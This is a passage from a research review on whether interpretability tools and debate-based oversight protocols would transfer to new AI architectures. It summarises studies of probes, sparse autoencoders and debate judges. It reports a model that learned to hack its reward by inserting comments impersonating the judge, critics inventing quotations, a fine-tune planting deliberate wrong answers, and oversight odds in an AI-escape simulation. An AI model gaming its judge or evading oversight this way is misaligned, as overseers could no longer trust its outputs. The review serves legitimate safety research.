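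| Natural abstractions | Its concepts roughly match human ones | A capable system predicts the world well with concepts that do not translate into ours |
| Platonic representation | Its representations resemble those of other models, more so as it improves | Similarity stops rising, or falls, as models improve |

### How researchers compare two networks

Researchers cannot compare two networks number by number, because each network stores information in its own coordinates. One alternative is model stitching, in which researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the result through a simple learned translation, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the two original networks have compatible representations at that point. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which this worked for two vision networks trained on different collections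 of photographs.

Their own main measure compares neighbors. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. If two of the ten matched, that item scored 0.2. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

More capable language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten. That is still far above the score of about 0.01 expected from two unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

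### What remains after closer measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures exaggerate the similarity of large models. Larger models usually represent each item with a longer vector, and long vectors can look related by chance when the sample is small. Larger models also have more layers to compare. A network of 12 layers and one of 24 give 288 pairs of layers, and researchers often report only the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs.

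Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity chance would produce by randomly shuffling the captions among the images many times and recomputing the best match each time. They then subtracted a threshold based on the shuffled scores and rescaled the remainder. This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with centered kernel alignment, which compares similarities among all the items at once. With the neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

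*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. In a larger set, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score remained stable when they let the number of neighbors grow with the set, to 1% of all items. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organize the details differently.

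Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, similarity to vision models stopped rising with ability as measured by reasoning benchmarks. This kind of evidence would count against the Platonic hypothesis, although the researchers held the vision models fixed.

Two later papers dispute parts of this account. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. More capable models share more of these links, so the paper argues that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. The trend weakens when the lengths of the links must also match.

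In reply, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbor. These links make up about 88% of those the models share, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor measure. They also think that Gröger and colleagues may have removed a real trend by adjusting the best match over all layers. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges, and they attribute at least part of the collapse on large sets to a finer standard of comparison.

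These disagreements are mostly about images and text, so they matter most for an architecture that drops language. A researcher studying a robot controller might recognize features for people or vehicles but not the finer distinctions a safety monitor would need. The outlook is better for an architecture that keeps language. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the large sets. Six language models from different families also ordered descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

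### Whether shared data explains the similarity

Today's networks may be similar because they learn mostly from photographs people took and text people wrote. A system trained on other data, such as measurements at a microscopic scale, might form quite different concepts. Koepke and colleagues say one would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad agreement they found. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that available hardware favors some designs over others. Both factors could make networks more similar than they have to be.

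The objection matters little for an architecture that still uses language. Its developers would probably train it on much the same text, and an interpretability researcher could reuse a familiar concept whatever caused the network to learn it. The objection is more serious for a robot controller that learns from touch and movement. Huh and colleagues report that robotics has not shown the same level of convergence as vision and language, and they do not expect systems built for a single narrow task to converge.

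The argument based on simple solutions may also depend on how developers train the network. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the preference for simplicity as a tendency of deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. A new architecture might keep this tendency if it is trained the same way, but might lose it if it learns by another process.

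### Similar features with different algorithms

Measures of representational similarity compare what networks represent but not how they use it, so two networks can look similar even if they compute differently. For example, two programs can sort the same list of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighboring names and the other by splitting the list into halves. Both represent the same names, but an explanation of how the first program sorts them would not describe the second.

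Even models that share the transformer architecture can perform the same task in different ways. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family use a small group of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. In other families, the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread across many components. This difference is direct evidence against the strong form of universality.

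Vision models provide some evidence on the other side. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* describes a method for finding features and connections that two models share. A few hundred shared features were usually enough to produce 89–98% of the classification accuracy of each model's full circuits. But the method looks for shared structure, and even if a shared circuit is enough to recognize a rabbit, one model may also have circuits that the other lacks.

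Some findings should therefore transfer better than others. If a new model also represents deception, researchers could train a probe to detect it, but they would probably need to do new work to explain how the model decides whether to deceive.

### The argument from sparsity

Sparse methods may work even if different architectures don't learn similar internals. A general system has to know about medieval history, plumbing and tax law, but answering a question about a leaking pipe requires little of that knowledge. This is because tasks in the world vary so much, so it should hold for any architecture. If researchers can break a system's activity into parts that are mostly inactive at any moment, they need to examine only the few that are active. They could still try to label those parts even if none matched anything in a transformer.

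The argument is weakest where it infers what the network is like from what the task is like. A system could use a small part of its knowledge and still spread that part across all of its activity. Sparse autoencoders handle this problem when the activity is a sum of fixed directions. They would do worse if a new network encoded information in the relationship between two directions, or in how its state changed over many steps. For example, a model with latent reasoning might build up one idea over 50 steps, none of which means much alone.

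A sparse description is also weak evidence that the network itself works that way, because training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using many features. To check how repeatable the results are, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained two sets of autoencoders on the same small transformer and matched each feature in one set with the feature in the other whose activity was most similar. The average correlation was 0.81, so some features depended on the training run. This variation also limits how well features could match across architectures. The average correlation between a transformer and a state-space model was 0.74.

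The sparsity argument therefore gives a good reason to try decomposition on any new system, but the right kind of decomposition may change.

### Definitions that apply to any computation

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The test, which relies on activation patching, has four steps:

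1. Write down the suspected algorithm, with a variable S for the sum of the first two numbers.
2. Identify the part of the network's activity that is supposed to store S.
3. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, where S should be 9, and record that part.
4. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, replace the same part with the recorded activity, and check the answer.

The network normally answers 6 to the second problem. If the hypothesis is right, the altered network should answer 12, because it now adds 3 to 9. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of problems. If the network always gives the predicted answer, the algorithm describes the network well at this level of detail.

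The test requires only that researchers can record and replace parts of the computation. It doesn't depend on attention or language, so they could also use it on a state-space model or a robot controller. But they have to think of the right algorithm first, and they need to limit how S may be encoded. If they allowed an arbitrarily complicated translation between the network and the algorithm, the translation could carry out the algorithm itself, and almost any network would seem to match. Researchers often look for S along fixed directions, which might not suit a new architecture.

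The 2026 experiment that changed which person the word "smart" described is a similar test, but it covers only one grammatical relationship. Nobody has a causal account of everything a frontier model does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is pursuing another approach called heuristic arguments. Suppose a system causes harm only if two internal checks fail together, and each fails on one input in a thousand. Testing 10,000 random inputs would probably reveal nothing. Researchers using a heuristic argument would first assume that the failures are independent and estimate the risk at one in a million, then raise the estimate if they found that both checks rely on the same component. In principle, the method could apply to any computation that researchers can write down. ARC has worked mostly on the theory and on networks far smaller than commercial models.

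Formal work on convergence is also at an early stage. Shi and colleagues prove theorems about which similarities should recur across training runs, but only for two simple kinds of model. Experiments confirmed the main predictions for those models, but several predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists newer theories of concepts that stay stable across different ways of describing the world, and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the agenda.

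### Architectures that remove what the tools rely on

A more general objection is that interpretability assumes both that the low-level structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for its tools to keep working and that researchers can use this structure to predict whether a system is safe. A new architecture could break the first assumption even if it performed the same task. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, can in principle run any program that an ordinary computer can. But someone who could debug a program on the computer would still have little idea how to debug it on the grid.

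Automated design has produced a practical example of this worry. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit had no connection to the path between input and output, but the circuit stopped working without them. The circuit used electromagnetic effects between neighboring components, which a wiring diagram would not show.

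The chip's diagram was misleading, but removing the parts showed that they mattered. Methods based on intervention, such as causal abstraction, can therefore reveal unexpected dependencies if researchers know which parts to change. Methods based on a particular component, such as an attention head, do not carry over to an architecture that lacks it.

The relevant computation can also move outside the network. An AI agent might keep its plans in a file and reread them later, and a probe trained to detect planning inside the model could miss them. If the file is in plain language, an overseer can read it, which would favor oversight protocols. If it contains vectors, neither oversight protocols nor interpretability has an easy solution.

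Defenders of interpretability can accept that they will have to rebuild some tools and still expect to succeed, since they already routinely retrain sparse autoencoders for each new model. Time may be the harder problem, because inventing a tool for an unfamiliar kind of computation can take a new line of research. AI systems that design architectures could also shorten the time between changes, so interpretability researchers might always be a generation behind, even if they could eventually explain every architecture.

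## Experiments with oversight protocols and their dependence on language models

After a change of architecture, protocol researchers would have to redo much of their work if their results came from the language models that took part in the debates, but little of it if the results came from the rules of debate. Some experiments help to separate these two explanations because they used other debaters, other judges or a medium other than text.

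### Debates without language models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a digit game that used neither language nor trained debaters. Two players revealed pixels to a judge that could not see the whole image. One player had to name the digit honestly, and the other had to lie. The judge was a small convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images, which the researchers had trained to read digits from a few random pixels. The player whose digit the judge rated more likely won.

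The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when it saw six pixels picked at random, while the honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the players picked the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was strict because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to succeed.

The players were search programs that simulated 10,000 ways the game might continue before each move and used the judge to score the results. These programs have almost nothing in common with a transformer, so the game shows that debate can work with a very different kind of debater. But when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

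However, every pixel the players revealed was real, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. The players could also consult the judge thousands of times before each move, which would be impossible with a human judge.

The medium also limited what an honest player could prove. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so a player who truthfully said "5" could not point to the gap that rules out an 8. Successful lies tended to pass off another digit as an 8 or a 9. A debate over a robot's video recordings might have a similar weakness, since a recording shows what the robot did but not what it would do in other circumstances.

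Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people play all the roles. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotes they chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

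Michael and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and kept the human judges. Debate no longer did better than consultancy. This is close to an experiment on changing the debater's architecture, but the comparison was rough because the AI debaters joined partway through the study. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the students, or that their prompts did not bring out its full ability. If so, the debaters' skill mattered more than their architecture. Even in the human debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes occurred when the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

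*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes debate and several related protocols as games in which the players can exchange any kind of message. Hammond and Adam-Day tested such protocols on a toy problem without language, deciding whether two diagrams of dots and lines have the same structure, and also used language models to check computer code. The judge is a neural network that learns how to question the other side from examples with known answers. Debate without language would require such examples for each new medium, and a person who wanted to take over as judge would first have to learn what the networks' messages meant.

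### Language-model debates in 2024 and 2025

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same reading test but had language models debate them. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. The debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. These results fit the view that GPT-4 had failed earlier because it lacked skill.

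More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. But when judges heard from a lone consultant, they made more mistakes the more persuasive the consultant was.

In these debates the judge lacked a document that the debaters had read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and images, and made about 5 million calls to language models. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It beat a harder baseline, a judge who answers alone, when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but otherwise it helped little or not at all.

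Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly responsible for the weak results. Developers fine-tune language models to answer questions directly, which gives the models less training in weighing the two sides of a debate. If they are right, a new architecture trained the same way could have the same weakness.

Neither study trained the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the reading test in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, the training improved the judge's accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, and the debaters learned to quote the text more.

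Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight holds up as the overseen system pulls ahead of its overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings in a game differ by 400 points, the weaker one should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%

They fitted curves that relate a model's general rating to its skill as an overseer or as an adversary in four games. They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (where players look for a hidden traitor), 10.0% in finding sabotage in code, and 9.4% in a simulation where an AI tries to escape from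 a company. All four rates fall when the systems are stronger.

Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters became no better at fooling them. These curves might not fit a new architecture, though. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, so a robot controller wouldn't have one. A new kind of language model would, but it could be much more persuasive than transformers with the same rating, which would make the curve for debaters wrong.

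### Debate as a source of training rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether a weaker judge could use debate to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. Developers could then use these labels as training rewards. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In the debates, a second copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 colored-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the full problem and the proposed answer.

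They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The table's last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer on its own instead of summarizing what the debaters had said.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
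|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt, and a simpler one cut the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, since removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the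 three pairs where debate helped.

Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train a model on a judge's verdicts. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They tested whether debate would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problems.

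Without a critic, the judge soon became unreliable. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete.

In the debate version, the same model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge stayed reliable much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines (2.1 of 4.7 points).

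Debate also let the critic cheat. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, which the judge tended to accept. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Giving the solver a rebuttal nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

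Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. They argue that this may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. The first model with a new architecture would be an exception, because a transformer would have to judge a model less like itself. The experiment did not test how well that would work.

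### Human judges and model judges

People will still be available as judges after a change of architecture, so it matters whether debate helps them in particular. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known technologies. About half of the people started with a mistaken belief about the technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

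That is a real gain, but people still chose the wrong one of two answers over 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, worked better. The combined votes were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop was not statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less room to improve than the people did. In a fairer comparison, the prompt first gave the model either a correct or a mistaken belief. Of the five larger models, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly. The benefit to people therefore seems more dependable than the benefit to models, but the difference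 is smaller than the paper's title suggests.

Human weaknesses would also remain after a change of architecture. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than if it had always accepted the model's answer. In the main experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols and draw no conclusion about longer debates. But people could defer in the same way to any system that is usually right, whether or not it is a transformer.

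How much people benefit may also depend on whether a person or a language model is arguing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that the truth's advantage over falsehood, on which debate relies, was smaller when language models tried to persuade people than when other people did. One explanation it considers is that the models were more persuasive in general. If so, a more persuasive architecture could shrink the advantage further. However, the study concerned persuasion rather than debate, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that having an opponent makes an important difference, since persuasiveness helped the judge in debates but hurt the judge in consultancy.

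### Images and other media

Experiments with images only partly test what would happen if a new architecture did not use language. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included an image task in which the debaters and the judge all saw the picture. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about images that the judge cannot see. In both, the debaters argued in words.

According to the latter paper, its debaters must be able to follow the rules of a debate, describe an image in detail and defend an answer coherently. Even then, an eloquent model that invents details can mislead the judge. The general form of the protocol carries over to other tasks, but it depends on guidelines written for the task, and researchers would need new ones for a task such as acting in a complex environment.

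Letting the judge see the image does not remove the problem. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) notes that models often underuse images and that a judge may reward a fluent explanation that does not match the picture. On one test of judging, the best model scored 75–80%, while people scored over 90%. One way to check whether a judge uses the image is to alter it, leave the text alone and see whether the verdict changes. But if the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image or may have looked at it and missed the alteration. Developers would face the same difficulty if they asked a model to judge a robot from video.

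Debaters could also exchange vectors instead of words. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models debated this way, though its aim was not oversight. This format might suit models with latent reasoning, but a human judge could not follow it.

### Probes and language-model monitors

None of these experiments compares a protocol with interpretability. Two studies from 2025 come closer by giving the same task to language models that read only the text and to probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

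*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given instructions or extra training for the task, and needed far less computation. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes were better at recognizing harmful prompts than considerably larger language models.

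Neither study included debaters, so the results show only that probes can match or beat a language model working alone, which is the simplest kind of judge. The results also concern information present in the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internal activity.

After a change of architecture, a language model could read the new system's messages immediately, as long as the system still wrote in ordinary language, while a probe would be useless until researchers retrained it on the new system's activity. If the new system reasoned in vectors, the language model would have less to read. A retrained probe could still use the vectors and might detect something that no longer appeared in the text, but researchers would have to test it on the new system to find out.

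### What a new architecture would replace

The next table lists the debate experiments and what researchers would have to replace to repeat each one with a new kind of system.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Medium | Training | Replace if language stays | Replace if language goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (digit game) | Search programs | Image classifier | Pixels | Judge, in advance | Nothing | Nothing |
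| Michael and colleagues | People, GPT-4 | People | Text with quotes | None | GPT-4 | Debaters, medium |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Neural networks | Neural networks | Messages about graphs, text about code | Debaters and judge | Debaters in the code test | The whole code test |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models, people | Text with quotes | None | Debaters | Debaters, medium, model judges |
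| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Language models | Language models | Text, some images | None | Debaters | Debaters, medium, judges |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Language models | Language model | Text with quotes | Debaters | Debaters, with new training | Everything |
| Engels and colleagues | Language models | Language models | Text | None | Debaters, fitted curves | Everything |
| Elasky and colleagues | Language models | Language models | Text about code and grids | None | Debaters | Critic's medium, judges' instructions |
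| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Language model | Weaker language model | Text about mathematics | Debaters | Debaters, with new training | Everything |
| Carro and colleagues | Language models | People, language models | Text | None | Debaters | Debaters, medium, model judges |
| Recchia and colleagues (short debates) | Language model | People | Text | None | Debater | Debater, medium |

Debate helped a judge who lacked information whether the debaters were search programs, people or language models, so this finding doesn't depend on language or the habits of pretrained models. It is the best experimental evidence that a protocol can keep working after a change of architecture. Each time, the debaters could show the judge evidence that they could not fake, either pixels or verified quotes. For a robot, secure sensor recordings might serve the same purpose. But dangerous systems may reason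 better than their judges as well as know more, and the evidence that debate helps a judge who reasons less well than the debaters comes almost entirely from language models.

Many other results do depend on how particular models behave. Some judges check a critic's claims, some repeat them, and some tend to accept long answers. This behavior varies even among transformers, as the three successes and two failures in Elasky and colleagues' experiment show. Defenders of interpretability are therefore right that protocol results do not automatically carry over to a new system, but this is also true when the new system is another transformer, so architecture may matter less here than training.

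If models with a new architecture still use language, the experiments should be fairly easy to repeat. Researchers could reuse the same questions, rules, human judges and scoring methods, much as interpretability researchers can keep the procedure for training a sparse autoencoder. The reinforcement learning experiments would be the most expensive to repeat, but they are also the most relevant to safety because they show what debaters learn to do when cheating is rewarded.

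If the new system does not use language, most of the experiments cannot be run unless a separate language model argues in its place. For example, BDH-CQ, the model that solves grid puzzles without words, could propose a grid, and a language model could criticize it. Elasky and colleagues' critic did essentially this when its criticism was that a proposed rule did not fit one of the grids. The critic would have to recognize wrong answers better than the judge does, and it would probably have to learn alongside the system it criticizes. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, training with a critic that did not itself learn gave results similar to or worse than training without one. The approach also works only if a language model can understand the output, which is more likely for a grid or a computer program than for the commands that move a robot's joints.

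## Experiments that move interpretability from transformers to other architectures

Researchers have tested debate with several kinds of debater, but most interpretability researchers have studied one kind of network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, finds that researchers developed and evaluated interpretability methods mainly on transformers that write text one token at a time. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) list work on "a broader range of models and model families" among the field's open problems.

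Most of the exceptions concern recurrent language models, which carry a state of fixed size from each token to the next. The two main examples are Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, which uses a simplified form of attention. Both perform about as well as transformers of the same size, so researchers can compare the architectures fairly directly.

A method transfers if it works when researchers apply it from scratch to the new model. Researchers would save much more work if their findings transferred, meaning that the new model contains what they had already found in transformers.

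### Tools that needed few changes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV. The first was steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activity. To find the vector, researchers give the model many two-choice questions, such as whether it consents to a change in how it speaks, and record its activity at the answer. They then compute

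v = (average activity for answers that show the behavior) − (average activity for answers that do not)

Adding v should make the behavior more likely, and subtracting it should make the behavior less likely. Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviors. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. In both models, steering barely affected some behaviors, such as refusing requests. Among the larger models, RWKV often responded less than the transformer Llama 2, but more consistently.

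The recurrent models' running state was also a new place to intervene. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for the state and added the vector once, just before the model's reply. With a vector for writing in French, RWKV responded to an English request for a story about dogs with a story in French. Steering the state and the ordinary activations together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects.

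The second tool, the tuned lens, shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Researchers train a simple translation for each layer that converts its activity into the format of the last layer, and then decode the result as usual. The method relies on each layer adding its output to a running total, which modern recurrent models also do. As in transformers, the decoded predictions improved from layer to layer. Mamba differed in its earliest layers, where the lens returned the token the model had just read, which could mislead a researcher. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same table of vectors to read and produce tokens, a design choice unrelated to its recurrent state.

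The third experiment is the closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could identify the right answer to hard questions with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 11 tasks, one simple probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer BTLM, and another scored 0.76 and 0.69. On Mamba, the first probe scored 0.98 on one task but close to 0.5 on two others. A related method, which looks for unusual activity when the model is about to answer incorrectly, did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

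Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box." This is good evidence that methods transfer, but it does not show that findings do, because the researchers computed every steering vector and trained every lens and probe on the same model they tested it on. They did not test tools for finding circuits.

Editing a fact requires more knowledge of a model's structure than training a probe does. Researchers first use activation patching to find the layers and token positions that matter when the model recalls, for example, which city a landmark is in. They then change some of the weights in those layers so that the model names a different city. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau applied this approach to Mamba in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Researchers usually edit a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Mamba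 has no such blocks, so they have to choose other weights to edit. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have adapted knowledge editing, steering, the tuned lens and tests of circuit analysis to other architectures "with varying success."

### Whether the same features appear

To test whether findings transfer, Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. The models are about the same size and use the same tokenizer and training data. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, ran the models on a million tokens of web text, and found the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature.

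The average correlation between autoencoders for Pythia and Mamba was 0.74, which was 0.07 lower than for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same transformer. Most of that gap also appeared without a change of architecture, since the correlation was 0.76 between autoencoders for two Pythia models with different random starting points.

The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The best match from a larger pool tends to be better, even if the models are no more alike.

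More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in a matched pair could respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. This matters for safety because a feature for deception would probably be complex. A researcher might find a similar feature in a new model but would have to check again which kinds of deception activate it.

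Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer was most likely to have its match around Mamba's twelfth. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of features, so a catalog of the transformer's neurons would have been nearly useless after a change to Mamba. They repeated the experiment with RWKV and got similar but slightly lower correlations.

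Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report much stronger agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each feature, they recorded only whether it was active on each token. They measured the overlap between two features with the Jaccard index:

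J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

They then matched each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that gave the highest J. They classified 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) as aligned with a Pythia feature.

However, two features counted as aligned if J was above 0.35, and the highest score for any pair was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.35 means they share about 52% of their active tokens, and 0.41 means about 58%. A probe that missed over 40% of the relevant tokens would not usually count as a copy of the original.

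Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing the range of scores. They acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison and suggest that future work measure the overlap between random pairs. A baseline is essential because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features each active on 1% of tokens would have a J of about 0.005, but two each active on 55% would have a J of 0.38.

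They also acknowledge that the autoencoders' different sizes are a confound. The Pythia autoencoder, which they downloaded, had 32,768 features, while the one they trained for Mamba had 12,288. The larger dictionary gave each Mamba feature more possible matches, which may have inflated the agreement. The smaller dictionary may also have forced unrelated patterns in Mamba into a single feature.

The second possibility affects their account of how the models differ. One of the three features that did not align was active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia was active only on line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state leads it to combine unusual formatting patterns that a transformer can represent separately. They argue that if the dictionary were merely too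 small, it would have combined patterns more randomly. But they call this argument qualitative and present their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on one pair of features. Researchers could test it by training autoencoders of equal size on both models.

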